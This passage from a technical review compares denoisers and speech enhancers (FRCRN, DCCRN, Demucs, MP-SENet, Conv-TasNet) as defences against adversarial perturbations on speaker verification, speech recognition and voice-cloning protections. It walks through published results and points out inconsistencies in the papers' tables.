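| GRA | DCCRN trained on attacks | 33.22 | 10.73 | 4.78 |
| SSED | None | 32.43 | 18.62 | 6.94 |
| SSED | FRCRN trained on noise | 32.38 | 18.07 | 5.26 |
| SSED | FRCRN trained on attacks | 40.02 | 1.31 | 4.46 |
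| SSED | DCCRN trained on attacks | 40.51 | 1.31 | 4.49 |
| SSED | SSED-type remover trained on attacks | 42.64 | 1.21 | 4.12 |
| SSED | Remover trained jointly with the attack | 50.29 | 1.21 | 4.08 |

The noise-trained FRCRN had almost no effect against MI-FGSM. The attack-trained version removed nearly 60% of the error energy, which left about 64% of the error's amplitude. It cut the EER by almost half, to 30.67%, but a verifier with that error rate is useless in practice. Results for female speakers were similar. Their EER was 53.72% without a denoiser, 53.13% with the noise-trained FRCRN and 31.34% with the attack-trained one. The attack-trained FRCRN came closer to a usable result on the second speaker encoder, where it cut the EER for male speakers from 18.01% to 5.50%. With the noise-trained version, the EER was 18.10%.

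The training noise, at 28 to 36 dB, was as faint as the MI-FGSM and SSED perturbations, so a mismatch in loudness can't explain the failure.

But the noise had little variety. It came from NOISEX-92, a collection of babble, factory, car and radio noise, white and pink noise, and various military sounds, according to the University of Cambridge's *NOISEX-92* page. SPIB's *Noise data*, a public signal archive's description of material from the same source, lists 15 recordings of 235 seconds each, less than an hour in total. Eight are of fighter jets, a destroyer, tanks or a machine gun. The third URGENT Challenge offered more than 500 times as much noise. A network trained on so few recordings may learn their particular sounds instead of how to remove noise in general. The collection did include white noise, though, and perturbations such as FAKEBOB's have a similar spectrum, so the training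 set probably included something resembling an attack.

A more serious gap is that Chen and colleagues don't report how well the noise-trained FRCRN removed its own training noise. A network that outputs its input unchanged already scores 28 to 36 dB on these mixtures, and the Wiener gain suggests that denoising could improve little on that. The results on MI-FGSM speech look much like copying, since the scores all barely changed. FRCRN may have learned to remove faint factory and cockpit noise without that skill carrying over to perturbations, or it may never have learned to remove anything so faint. Testing it on speech with NOISEX-92 noise at about 31 dB would have shown which.

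How far this result generalises depends on why the noise-trained FRCRN copied its input. If an hour of noise was too little to learn from, a better noise-trained denoiser might remove some of the perturbation. The other possibility is that noise this faint is nearly impossible to separate from speech. Perturbations would then be easier to remove than noise of the same loudness, since training on attacks gained almost 4 dB. That would fit the theory that a denoiser can learn from the way a perturbation depends on the speech and the victim model.

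The two versions of FRCRN may have differed in their loss as well as their training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained the attack-trained version with SI-SNR as its only loss. The original recipe in *FRCRN* adds the squared error of the mask, and Chen and colleagues don't specify which loss was used for the noise-trained version. Both losses reward a network for getting closer to the clean speech, so a difference in loss probably didn't cause the failure, but it would make the comparison less controlled.

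### Restoring the waveform and protecting the verifier

Larger improvements in SI-SNR did not reliably protect the verifier better. Against MI-FGSM, the attack-trained DCCRN improved SI-SNR by only 0.22 dB, compared with 3.87 dB for FRCRN, but it reduced the EER almost as much. Against GRA, it slightly lowered SI-SNR but still achieved a lower EER than FRCRN. Evidently, DCCRN changed the perturbation so that it affected the verifier less, without reducing the total error.

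DCCRN's mean squared error even rose, from 22.67 to 74.38 for MI-FGSM and from 14.23 to 70.43 for GRA. This looks as if DCCRN had added far more error than it removed, but a small change in volume is a likelier explanation, since SI-SNR ignores volume and mean squared error doesn't. The scores of the unprocessed adversarial speech imply that the speech has an average power of about 30,000 in the paper's units. Changing the volume by 4% would therefore add

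$$0.04^2 \times 30{,}000 \approx 50$$

to the squared error, which is close to the actual increase for both attacks. Hu and colleagues designed DCCRN to train on SI-SNR, which doesn't penalise such a change. A listener would hardly notice it, and neither, most likely, would a verifier.

One reason for a drop in volume could be that this version of DCCRN can't output a mask with a magnitude above 1. To restore a bin that a perturbation has weakened, the model needs a mask slightly above 1, unless it makes the whole recording quieter. This explanation is only a guess, and DCCRN's two scores agree on SSED speech, which suggests that the volume didn't change there.

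Against MI-FGSM, adding Gaussian noise protected the attacked verifier better than either attack-trained network did. With noise at 25 dB, the EER for male speakers fell to 13.03%, less than half that of the attack-trained FRCRN. The noise presumably disrupts the perturbation's pattern, as rounding does. It also made the waveform much worse, lowering SI-SNR from 31.23 to 23.92 dB and raising mean squared error from 22.67 to 138.93. On the second encoder, the attack-trained FRCRN did slightly better, with an EER of 5.50% compared with 5.92% for added noise.

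Other generic defences involved a similar trade-off. A generative network that resynthesised the speech reduced the EER to 13.69% but raised Whisper's WER from 4.82% to 8.75%. AAC, an audio compression format, reached an EER of 21.58%. Median smoothing, which replaces each sample with the middle value of itself and its two neighbours, reduced the EER to only 38.66% and damaged the waveform most, with an SI-SNR of 15.41 dB.

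Attack training is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to preserve the recording as well as protect the verifier. On PESQ, an automatic measure of perceived quality with a maximum of 4.5, MI-FGSM speech scored 3.64 before processing, 4.03 after the attack-trained FRCRN and 3.16 with added noise. However, both attack-trained networks increased Whisper's WER on GRA speech, and they made the pitch slightly less faithful for all three attacks. Chen and colleagues report no results for clean speech passed through these networks, although most recordings that reach a real verifier are clean.

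The noise-trained FRCRN succeeded only on SSED speech, where it reduced Whisper's WER from 6.94% to 5.26%, more than halfway back to the clean 4.08%, while SI-SNR dropped by 0.05 dB. It therefore can't have been copying SSED speech exactly. Rounding, compression, smoothing and added noise also lowered the WER on this speech, to between 5.01% and 6.49%. (The paper's text describes these WERs as increases, but its table shows an increase only for the generative network.) SSED was trained against a speaker encoder and harmed Whisper only as a side effect, so almost any small change may be enough to undo much of that harm.

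### Why SSED perturbations were easier to remove

Attack training worked far better against SSED than against the iterative attacks. SI-SNR rose to about 40 dB, and the EER for male speakers fell to 1.31%, almost its clean value. Chen and colleagues suggest that denoisers can learn the perturbations of a feedforward generator more easily than those of an iterative attack.

There are good reasons to expect this. The trained SSED generator uses the same weights for every recording, and a denoiser of similar size may well be able to approximate it. The generator consists of convolutional layers, so the change it makes to each sample depends mainly on the surrounding audio. It is also smooth, so similar recordings get similar perturbations.

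MI-FGSM gives the defender none of these advantages. At every step, it runs the whole recording through the victim model, whose embedding summarises all of it, so a sound at the beginning can affect the perturbation at the end. The attack then keeps only the sign of the accumulated gradient. If that gradient changes from 0.0001 to -0.0001 for one sample, the sample moves a full step in the opposite direction. A denoiser would have to reproduce many of these nearly arbitrary signs to predict the perturbation from the audio.

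But the SSED results have another possible cause. The generator in these tests had trained together with a remover, and this training rewarded it for perturbations that the remover could undo. The remover has the same architecture as the generator. It receives the adversarial speech $x'$ and outputs its own noise signal $n'$ and mask $m'$, which give the restored speech:

$$\hat{x} = x' + \epsilon\,(n' \odot m')$$

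Removal is perfect if $n' = -n$ and $m' = m$. The two networks minimise a shared loss,

$$L = 0.94\,L_G + 0.06\,L_R, \qquad L_R = 0.2\,\|m - m'\|_2 + 0.8\,\|n + n'\|_2$$

in which $L_G$ is the generator's own loss and $L_R$ measures the remover's mistakes. The generator can lower $L_R$ by making its perturbations more predictable.

To measure the effect of this cooperation, Chen and colleagues also trained a generator by itself and then trained a remover on its output. All the generators and removers in this test had the SSED architecture:

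| Generator | Remover | SI-SNR before and after (dB) | Male EER before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | Trained afterwards | 33.19 → 36.41 | 23.99 → 1.53 |
| Trained with a remover | Trained separately | 32.43 → 42.46 | 18.62 → 1.21 |
| Trained with a remover | The one it trained with | 32.43 → 50.29 | 18.62 → 1.21 |

The remover gained only 3.2 dB when the generator had trained alone, slightly less than the attack-trained FRCRN gained against MI-FGSM. A separately trained remover gained 10 dB when the generator had been trained to cooperate. Much of the waveform recovery on SSED speech therefore seems to come from joint training rather than from the feedforward design. FRCRN and DCCRN also benefited from joint training, because they were trained and tested on the cooperative generator's output.

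The EERs support the feedforward explanation better. With the uncooperative generator, the remover still cut the EER from 23.99% to 1.53%. GRA started from a higher EER, 32.09%, and attack-trained networks only reduced it to 10.73% or 13.58%. The comparison is rough because the denoisers had different architectures, and MI-FGSM was too strong an attack to compare easily with SSED. Still, the verifier was easier to protect from SSED than from GRA, even with the uncooperative generator.

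The SSED-type remover also did better than FRCRN and DCCRN on the same cooperative generator, by about 2 dB. Chen and colleagues conclude that knowing the generator's architecture helps. That could explain the gap, but so could two other differences. The remover works directly on the waveform, whereas FRCRN and DCCRN work on spectrograms. Its listed settings also include the weight that balances the errors in $n$ and $m$, so it may have trained on the generator's internal signals as well as on pairs of recordings.

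### Joint training needs a cooperative attacker

An SI-SNR of 50.29 dB meets Chen and colleagues' criterion for restoring the original speech, but joint training doesn't defend against an attacker, who has no reason to include $L_R$ in the loss and could instead reward the generator for perturbations that removers fail to remove.

Joint training was meant for voice privacy. *On the Generation and Removal of Speaker Adversarial Perturbation for Voice-Privacy Protection* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes a scenario in which a speaker disguises a recording from speaker recognition software and later wants the original back. It also suggests that investigators could undo the disguise to identify criminals. They would need the remover that matches the criminal's generator, and anyone who expected an investigation could use a different generator.

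The separately trained removers are a problem for people who want to protect their voices. Someone who can run the generator on enough clean speech can train a remover that brings the EER almost back to normal, without help from the generator's developers.

A few entries in the two papers conflict, but this doesn't change the main result. Chen and colleagues give the mean squared error of the same SSED speech as 17.45 in most tables but 1.80 in the joint-training table. The 1.80 is the figure for the separately trained remover, whose SI-SNR appears as both 42.64 and 42.46 dB. Guo and colleagues print the EER for female speakers under SSED as 9.27% instead of 19.27%, probably because of a missing digit.

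The noise-trained FRCRN's white-box EERs on SSED speech, 18.07% for men and 18.92% for women, are identical to those for median smoothing, so one pair is probably a copying error. The smoothing figures are more likely to be wrong. Smoothing cut the EER for male speakers on the second encoder from 12.17% to 4.93%, and it would be odd if it had almost no effect on the first. The noise-trained FRCRN had little effect on either encoder.

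### Other recordings and another language

Chen and colleagues repeated the SSED tests on VoxCeleb, which is mostly English, and AIShell, which is Mandarin, without retraining the denoisers. The noise-trained FRCRN failed again: on the main VoxCeleb trial list, the EER was 17.21% without it and 17.20% with it, and for men in AIShell, 34.25% and 34.13%. The attack-trained FRCRN reduced these EERs to 1.70% and 3.19%, compared with 1.46% and 1.22% on clean speech. DCCRN performed worse than FRCRN on Mandarin, particularly for women, whose EER was 9.38% with DCCRN, 4.11% with FRCRN and 2.87% on clean speech.

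Final SI-SNRs were lower than on LibriSpeech, but mostly because the perturbations were louder relative to the speech to begin with:

| Test speech | Adversarial speech (dB) | Gain from attack-trained FRCRN (dB) | Gain from jointly trained remover (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 32.43 | 7.6 | 17.9 |
| VoxCeleb | 30.59 | 6.4 | 17.2 |
| AIShell | 26.02 | 6.5 | 16.5 |

The denoisers learned properties of SSED perturbations that hardly depended on the speakers or the language. On AIShell, the noise-trained FRCRN did not remove the perturbation, even though the perturbation was louder than any noise in its training set.

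The table of black-box results on VoxCeleb almost certainly has two of the EERs for unprocessed speech swapped. As printed, the noise-trained FRCRN lowers the EER from 17.04% to 12.65% on one trial list and raises it from 12.59% to 17.11% on another, and these results seem to contradict this pattern. If the two unprocessed figures are swapped back, the EER barely changes, going from 12.59% to 12.65% on the first list and from 17.04% to 17.11% on the second. This matches the third list, where it went from 13.01% to 13.08%.

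These tests varied the speech while keeping the attack the same. Chen and colleagues trained a separate FRCRN and DCCRN for each of MI-FGSM, GRA and SSED, and tested each network only on the attack it was trained on. A real defender rarely knows which attack to expect. An FRCRN trained on MI-FGSM might also work against GRA, which uses gradients from the same victim model in a similar way, or it might do no better than the FRCRN trained on noise.

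## Ready-made speech enhancers tested on perturbed speech

Chen and colleagues trained their FRCRN on less than an hour of noise, and it left speaker-adversarial perturbations in place. Most people cleaning up a suspicious recording would instead download an enhancer already trained on far more noise. In one test, such an enhancer undid almost all of a perturbation's effect, but in others, enhancers made little difference.

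### Demucs and the Kenansville attack

In 2021, Sreeram and colleagues put Demucs, a ready-made time-domain enhancer, in front of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. Demucs's encoder condenses the waveform into a shorter sequence with more numbers at each step, a second network relates the steps to one another, and a decoder expands the result back into a waveform. Skip connections carry the output of each encoder layer straight to the matching decoder layer, which helps preserve fine detail. Demucs outputs waveform samples directly, so it can add sound to an empty bin, which FRCRN's mask can't do.

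This ability could matter against the Kenansville attack, which deletes every frequency component whose amplitude is below a threshold. Suppose a sound has four components with amplitudes 10, 3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the threshold is 1. The attack deletes half the components but only 0.41 of the 109.41 units of energy, so the SNR is about 24 dB. A higher threshold deletes more and lowers the SNR.

Kenansville is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so the same threshold produces the same audio whichever recogniser is the target. Unlike gradient-based perturbations, its changes aren't tailored to the recogniser's weights. The attack removes information from the audio, so the damage resembles that from packet loss or a bad phone line, which some enhancers learn to repair.

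Sreeram and colleagues tested both the stock version of Demucs and a version that they had fine-tuned for ten epochs on speech with faint white and pink noise. For the fine-tuning, they gave equal weight to the $L_1$ loss, the multi-resolution STFT loss and a perceptual distance:

$$D(x,\hat{x}) = \|F(x)-F(\hat{x})\|_1$$

$F$ denotes the activations of a fixed network trained on listeners' judgments. The formula has the same form as Liao and colleagues' feature-guided loss, which instead uses the victim model's activations.

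The test speech came from LibriSpeech. The table gives DeepSpeech's WERs in per cent:

| Attack SNR | No denoiser | Stock Demucs | Fine-tuned Demucs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 83.38 | 70.42 | 71.31 |
| 15 dB | 56.53 | 43.46 | 42.04 |
| 20 dB | 27.69 | 21.73 | 19.93 |
| 25 dB | 14.81 | 13.81 | 12.59 |
| 30 dB | 11.35 | 11.17 | 10.82 |
| No attack | 9.92 | 9.99 | 10.03 |

The attack added about 18 percentage points to the WER at 20 dB. The stock model removed a third of that increase and the fine-tuned model removed 44%, with almost no increase in WER on clean speech. MP3 compression, which also discards weak sounds, raised the WER at 20 dB to 36.22%. According to Sreeram and colleagues, the Kenansville paper tried adversarial training against its own attack. This reduced the error rate at 20 dB by about 36%, compared with 28% for the fine-tuned Demucs, but nearly doubled the error rate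 on clean speech.

Fine-tuning helped most clearly against the faintest attacks. At 30 dB, the attacks raised WER by only 1.4 points. The stock model removed 13% of that increase, and the fine-tuned model removed 37%. Training on faint noise and the perceptual loss are equally plausible explanations for the difference.

These results show that a ready-made enhancer can partly repair speech with missing components, but not whether Demucs removes a perturbation that an attacker has computed from the recogniser's gradients. Sreeram and colleagues left such white-box attacks to future work and suggested training the denoiser on attack-specific perturbations instead of random noise.

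Two later tests with speech recognisers were less encouraging. *TransferBreaker* (2026) put CleanUNet, a standard speech denoiser, in front of a fine-tuned Whisper and tested it on attacks transferred from another model. CleanUNet preserved accuracy on clean speech, but the WER on attacked Portuguese speech was 62.5%, compared with 21.7% for the paper's own defence.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) introduced an attack on speech tokenizers, which convert speech into discrete units for a language model. Whisper's WER on the perturbed speech was still 96.8% after an enhancer called Denoiser (probably Demucs, which Facebook released under that name) processed it. The paper suggests that enhancers can suppress the audible disturbance without restoring the original units. In both papers, a weak result for the enhancer makes the paper's own method look better.

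### Stripping SafeSpeech perturbations

Most tests of ready-made enhancers come from research on voice protection, in which people add perturbations to their own recordings to stop others from cloning their voices. The victim model is a voice-cloning system, and the would-be cloner runs the denoiser. The developers of these protections often run the tests themselves, and they have an interest in the enhancers failing.

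Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, tested their own protection against a cloner who fine-tunes a speech synthesiser on protected recordings. They compute the perturbation with gradients from a synthesiser called BERT-VITS2, by minimising

$$L = \|x'_{mel}-\hat{x}_{mel}\|_1 + \beta\Big(D_{KL}(\hat{x}_{mel}, z_{mel}) + \|\hat{x}_{mel}-z_{mel}\|_1\Big)$$

Here $x'$ is the protected recording, $\hat{x}$ is the synthesiser's output and $z$ is random noise. The subscript marks mel-spectrograms, which space frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The first term makes the protected recording so easy to reproduce that a synthesiser has little to learn from it. The terms in brackets push the synthesiser's output towards noise. Another penalty discourages audible changes.

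The perturbation is still fairly loud. Its $L_\infty$ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is three times the limit in Joshi and colleagues' attacks on a speech recogniser. The SNR is about 16 to 18 dB.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the perturbation with Demucs and with spectral gating, a traditional method that needs no training. A spectral gate estimates a noise level for each frequency and turns down every bin that falls below it. Like the Kenansville attack, it removes weak parts of the spectrum, so it can also damage speech. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of spectral gating against an attack on an audio language model. Full-strength gating always stopped the attack when it was played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on a phone, but the original digital file still succeeded 70%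 of the time.

After each treatment, Zhang and colleagues used the recordings to fine-tune BERT-VITS2, the same synthesiser that had supplied the gradients. They then measured the cloned speech's intelligibility with Whisper and its similarity to the real voice with a speaker encoder, where a similarity of 1 means identical embeddings.

| Recordings used for fine-tuning | WER of cloned speech (%) | Similarity to real voice |
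|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.0 | 0.604 |
| With random noise | 27.7 | 0.472 |
| Protected | 99.6 | 0.204 |
| Protected, then spectral gating | 69.3 | 0.233 |
| Protected, then Demucs | 57.3 | 0.284 |

Demucs reversed 56% of the increase in WER but only 20% of the loss in similarity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their protection is robust, because the clones remained poor and unlike the original. However, they count a voice as successfully cloned when the similarity exceeds 0.25, and the average clone met that standard only after Demucs was applied.

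They suggest that denoising removes some of the speaker's characteristics along with the perturbation. This is plausible, but the test has no control in which Demucs processes clean recordings before the fine-tuning. Such a control would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the perturbation and how much from Demucs itself.

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same kind of perturbation in *RVCBench*, a voice-cloning benchmark. They compared 18 systems that imitate a voice from a short reference clip without fine-tuning. They computed perturbations with SafeSpeech's main method, again using BERT-VITS2 and a limit of about 0.031, then ran a pretrained Demucs on the protected clips. Denoising slightly reduced the distortion of the cloned speech for some systems, but in most cases similarity and predicted quality stayed below the levels reached with clean clips.

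This independent result makes it less likely that Zhang and colleagues' findings are due only to a favourable choice of cloning system. But it has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues ran Demucs on audio sampled at 16,000 samples per second, which can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz, and then converted the result to each system's sampling rate. Some cloning systems use higher frequencies, so the conversion alone may have made their clones worse. Jin and colleagues also found that ordinary background noise made many clones less faithful, so some of the protection may come from how noisy the clip is rather than from a carefully computed pattern.

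### AntiFake and RoVo

Enhancers were much more successful against AntiFake, an earlier protection that adds a perturbation directly to the waveform to move its speaker embedding towards another person's. In *RoVo*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary enhancers, whereas *De-AntiFake* (2025) purified protected voices with diffusion models. They compared AntiFake with their own protection, RoVo, so they had an interest in RoVo doing better.

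RoVo encodes a recording with a neural audio codec, a network that compresses audio into a compact representation and reconstructs it. It changes this representation with PGD instead of adding a perturbation to the waveform, then decodes it, so the whole protected recording is a reconstruction. Kim and colleagues argue that enhancers can't easily separate these changes from the speech.

In the test, 1,090 clips from 109 speakers were protected with adversarial perturbations, run through enhancers and then given to voice-cloning systems. Three speaker verifiers judged the clones, and the protection succeeded when the verifier rejected the clone. The table gives the percentage of clones rejected for one cloning system, SV2TTS. The enhancer is MP-SENet, in a version trained on data from the Deep Noise Suppression (DNS) challenge, which covers a wide range of noise.

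| Verifier | No protection | AntiFake | AntiFake, enhanced | RoVo | RoVo, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblyzer | 0.7 | 92.4 | 3.0 | 84.9 | 51.5 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 22.4 | 98.4 | 49.1 | 89.2 | 77.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 68.1 | 100 | 95.8 | 99.8 | 98.8 |

When measured with Resemblyzer, MP-SENet removed almost all of AntiFake's protection, but when measured with Azure, it removed very little. Part of Azure's high rejection rate after enhancement is unrelated to AntiFake, because Azure rejected 68.1% of clones made from unprotected recordings. That doesn't fully explain the result, since with another cloning system, YourTTS, Azure rejected only 18% of unprotected clones but 89.8% of clones made from enhanced AntiFake recordings.

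Kim and colleagues also tested a version of MP-SENet trained on Voice Bank, a collection of speech recorded under controlled conditions. It removed less of AntiFake's protection than the DNS version did for all three cloning systems and all three verifiers. For SV2TTS and Resemblyzer, the rejection rate was 48.7% with the Voice Bank version and 3.0% with the DNS version. The two versions share an architecture and neither was trained on attacks, so the result bears on the question left open by Chen and colleagues' FRCRN. It suggests that training data can make a large difference even for a noise-trained denoiser. But the two datasets differ in more than the variety of their noise, so the comparison doesn't show which property helped.

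RoVo lost less protection than AntiFake in most comparisons, and enhancement sometimes increased its rejection rate. With YourTTS and Resemblyzer, the enhancer DeepFilterNet raised the rate from 70.7% to 96.3%. Kim and colleagues found that the enhancers had distorted the speech so badly that the clones no longer resembled the speaker. In their listening study, about half of the ratings described RoVo's protected speech as similar to the original voice. After enhancement, about 80% of the ratings described it as different.

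So a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that the perturbation is still there, because the enhancer itself may have ruined the voice. This still protects the speaker from cloning, but it is weak evidence of whether enhancers can remove adversarial perturbations. The listening study also suggests that RoVo changes voices considerably even before enhancement.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fourth cloning system, Tortoise, which they hadn't used to compute the perturbations. MP-SENet reduced AntiFake's rejection rate on Resemblyzer to 4.5%, while RoVo's fell only from 72.4% to 62.1%. The table lists AntiFake's drop on ECAPA-TDNN as 40.4 points, but the other rows imply a starting rate of 93.3% and therefore a drop of 50.4 points. Correcting this would make AntiFake look slightly worse but wouldn't change the conclusion.

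### Hiding a voice in street noise

Sang and Liu (2025), in *SceneGuard*, responded to the fragility of faint perturbations by making the protective noise audible. They quote SafeSpeech's Demucs result, in which similarity rose from 0.204 to 0.284, as evidence that denoising weakens such perturbations. Their own method adds real background sound that suits the recording, such as airport noise for speech recorded in an airport:

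$$x'(t) = x(t) + \gamma\, m(t)\, n(t)$$

The noise clip $n$ stays fixed. Gradient descent adjusts its overall strength $\gamma$ and a mask $m$, which sets the clip's loudness at each moment, to make the speaker's embedding less recognisable. The SNR stays between 10 and 20 dB.

Sang and Liu tested whether a cloner could remove the noise with spectral subtraction, which is related to spectral gating and subtracts an estimate of the average noise spectrum. The protected recordings had an average similarity of 0.937 to the originals. Spectral subtraction lowered this to 0.745, and they conclude that it had strengthened the protection.

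This conclusion is weak because Sang and Liu don't report the similarity for clean speech after spectral subtraction, and it would probably fall too. Removing frequencies above 3,400 Hz lowered the similarity further, to 0.704, and they explain that these frequencies help to identify a speaker. They also measured the recordings directly in this test, without cloning any voices, so their figures aren't comparable with SafeSpeech's.

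SceneGuard's noise is also unusually well suited to removal by a modern enhancer, because noise-trained denoisers learn to remove this kind of sound, often at similar SNRs. Sang and Liu argue that enhancers tend to preserve noise that fits the scene, but they didn't test a neural enhancer.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure success differently. In the SafeSpeech experiment, the same Demucs output shows a substantial recovery when measured by WER but only a small one when measured by speaker similarity. In the RoVo experiment, MP-SENet appears to defeat AntiFake when the clones are checked with Resemblyzer, but not when they are checked with Azure.

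How much an enhancer helps also depends on the victim model. Jin and colleagues gave the same denoised clips to 18 cloning systems, and denoising helped with only some of them. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, the WER after Denoiser was 96.8% for Whisper but 42.9% for another recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR. When Kim and colleagues applied MP-SENet to speech protected by AntiFake, Resemblyzer rejected 3% of the clones made by SV2TTS and 25% of those made by YourTTS. But AntiFake computes its perturbation for a particular cloning system, so the perturbation also differed in that comparison.

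The perturbation's loudness probably matters too, though this is mostly inferred from comparing different studies. SafeSpeech perturbations have an SNR of about 17 dB, and those in Chen and colleagues' MI-FGSM test about 31 dB. For example, if the perturbation is equally strong in every frequency bin, the effect of this difference can be calculated for a bin where the speech is 25 dB weaker than average. At an overall SNR of 31 dB, the speech in this bin is still 6 dB stronger than the perturbation, and the Wiener gain reduces the bin by only 1.9 dB. At 17 dB, the perturbation is 8 dB stronger than the speech, and the gain reduces the bin by 17 dB. A louder perturbation is therefore stronger than the speech in many more bins, where a noise-trained denoiser can detect and remove it.

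AntiFake fits this account. Kim and colleagues don't report its SNR, but its perturbation was evidently easy to hear. For SV2TTS, the protected speech scored only 2.26 out of 5 on an automatic quality measure. MP-SENet removed much of the audible perturbation, raising the score to 3.87.

A proper test would vary the loudness of one perturbation while keeping the enhancer the same. Sreeram and colleagues did this for the Kenansville attack, but that attack deletes sound instead of adding it. Zhang and colleagues halved the usual limit on their perturbation, which then protected less (WER 76.1%, similarity 0.302), but they didn't run an enhancer on the quieter version.

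Kim and colleagues attribute RoVo's better survival than AntiFake's to where the changes are. Their spectrograms show that enhancement largely removes AntiFake's distortions but leaves abnormal distortions in RoVo's speech at middle and low frequencies, where much of the energy of speech lies. Wiener gain theory also predicts that a denoiser will have difficulty removing a perturbation that overlaps strong speech. Loudness can't explain the difference, since RoVo's protected speech had an even lower quality score than AntiFake's, 2.09.

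However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because RoVo also reconstructs the entire recording through a codec. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would add AntiFake-style perturbations of equal energy either underneath strong speech or in pauses and weak frequency bands, and then measure how much of each an enhancer removes.

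## Time-domain denoisers built to estimate adversarial perturbations

Joshi and colleagues built the denoiser in *AdvEst* to help identify which attack algorithm had produced a recording, so the perturbation it removes matters more than the speech it leaves. The work was part of a US military research programme on tracing attacks to the tools behind them. Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, had already trained a network for this task. It condensed each recording into ten numbers, called an attack signature, and sorted recordings into clean speech and eight kinds of attack with 90.2% accuracy.

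That network took in the whole adversarial recording, almost all of which is speech. Joshi and colleagues argued that the speech tells the network nothing about the attack algorithm, so the network should get only the perturbation. For training recordings they could compute this exactly, as $\delta = x' - x$. An incoming recording has no clean version to subtract, so a denoiser $G$ has to estimate one:

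$$\hat{x} = G(x'), \qquad \hat{\delta} = x' - \hat{x}$$

This is much harder than it looks. Subtracting the true perturbation from the estimate gives

$$\hat{\delta} - \delta = x - \hat{x}$$

so the estimated perturbation has the same error as the denoised speech, with the sign reversed, but is a far weaker signal. Suppose the perturbation is 30 dB below the speech. A denoiser that copies its input then has an output SNR of 30 dB, which would be excellent in ordinary speech enhancement, and its estimate of the perturbation is silence. If the output SNR is 35 dB, the error in the estimate is still 56% as large as the perturbation. The attack-trained FRCRN that Chen and colleagues tested on MI-FGSM was slightly worse than this, at about 64%.

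### The generator

For $G$, Joshi and colleagues chose Conv-TasNet, which Luo and Mesgarani (2018), in *Conv-TasNet*, designed to separate the voices of people talking at the same time. It is still a starting point for new separation models, such as *EConv-TasNet* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. An encoder cuts the waveform into short overlapping segments and compares each segment $x$ with a set of learned filters $U$, which gives a list of features $w = xU$.
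2. A separator network looks at the features over time and outputs a mask $m$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature.
3. A decoder turns the masked features back into sound, $\hat{x} = (w \odot m)V$, and adds up the overlapping segments.

The structure resembles masking a spectrogram, except that training determines the filters. AdvEst has 128 filters, each 16 samples long, and moves forward 8 samples at a time. At 16,000 samples per second, the filters last 1 millisecond and the steps half a millisecond. Luo and Mesgarani note that most spectrogram-based separators use windows of at least 32 milliseconds, and the spectrograms in their own comparison advanced by 8 milliseconds. AdvEst's filters are therefore at least 32 times shorter than most spectrogram windows, and its steps are 16 times shorter than those in the comparison.

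Short filters are bad at distinguishing frequencies. A 32-millisecond window can separate frequencies about 31 Hz apart, while a 1-millisecond filter needs a gap of about 1,000 Hz, wider than the spacing between the harmonics of any speaking voice. The separator has to recover this detail by combining many encoder steps. AdvEst's separator has six convolutional layers, each spacing its inputs twice as far apart as the layer before. Joshi and colleagues give its receptive field (the stretch of input that can affect one output) as 511, without a unit. This would be 32 milliseconds if they count samples, or about a quarter of a second if they count encoder steps. Luo and Mesgarani's best network covered 1.53 seconds. An attack on a speaker recogniser computes its gradient from the entire recording, so some of what determines the perturbation probably lies outside AdvEst's receptive field.

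### Phase

The main argument for working on waveforms is that learned filters can separate signals by phase. Luo and Mesgarani found that Conv-TasNet had learned groups of filters tuned to the same frequency but to different phases. Suppose two such filters are a quarter of a cycle apart, and in one segment the speech has a strength of 10 in the first and 0 in the second, while the perturbation has strengths of 0 and 0.5. A mask that multiplies the first filter's output by 1 and the second's by 0 removes the perturbation and leaves the speech intact. In a magnitude spectrogram, both signals fall into the same bin, so any mask scales them together.

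A magnitude mask is limited because it leaves the phase of the audio unchanged. In bins where speech is much stronger than the perturbation, only the part of the perturbation in phase with the speech noticeably changes the magnitude. If the phases are random, this part has half of the perturbation's energy on average. Even a mask that restored every magnitude perfectly would remove only that half in these bins, a reduction of 3 dB.

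Luo and Mesgarani's results show that the limit matters when separating voices. On mixtures of two speakers, Conv-TasNet improved SI-SNR by 15.3 dB, while the best of three ideal magnitude masks, computed from the separate clean voices, improved it by 13.4 dB. Shortening Conv-TasNet's filters from 5 to 2 milliseconds raised its improvement from 14.5 to 15.3 dB, even though it also shortened the receptive field. But the two voices were within 5 dB of each other in loudness, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to a signal 30 dB below the speech. Complex masks like those of FRCRN and DCCRN can also correct phase, so a network can get past the 3 dB limit without working on waveforms.

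Joshi and colleagues made a time-domain model a requirement from the start and report no spectrogram-based denoiser for comparison.

### The discriminator

Joshi and colleagues first tried regression models, which learn to minimise a fixed distance to the clean speech, with $L_1$, $L_2$ and multi-resolution STFT losses. They compared these with a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) by how well each model's estimates worked for attack classification, and the GAN did better. They published no figures for this comparison, so the size of the GAN's advantage is unknown.

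A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator, here Conv-TasNet, turns adversarial speech into denoised speech. The discriminator $D$ scores recordings by how much they resemble real clean speech, and the generator learns to raise the scores of its outputs. "Adversarial" in the name refers to this competition, not to attacks. The GAN is conditional because the generator takes a recording as input instead of random numbers.

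One plausible reason for the GAN's success is that a discriminator can learn to respond strongly to any regular difference between denoised and clean speech, however faint, which the generator then has to remove. A leftover perturbation at 30 dB adds little to an $L_1$ loss.

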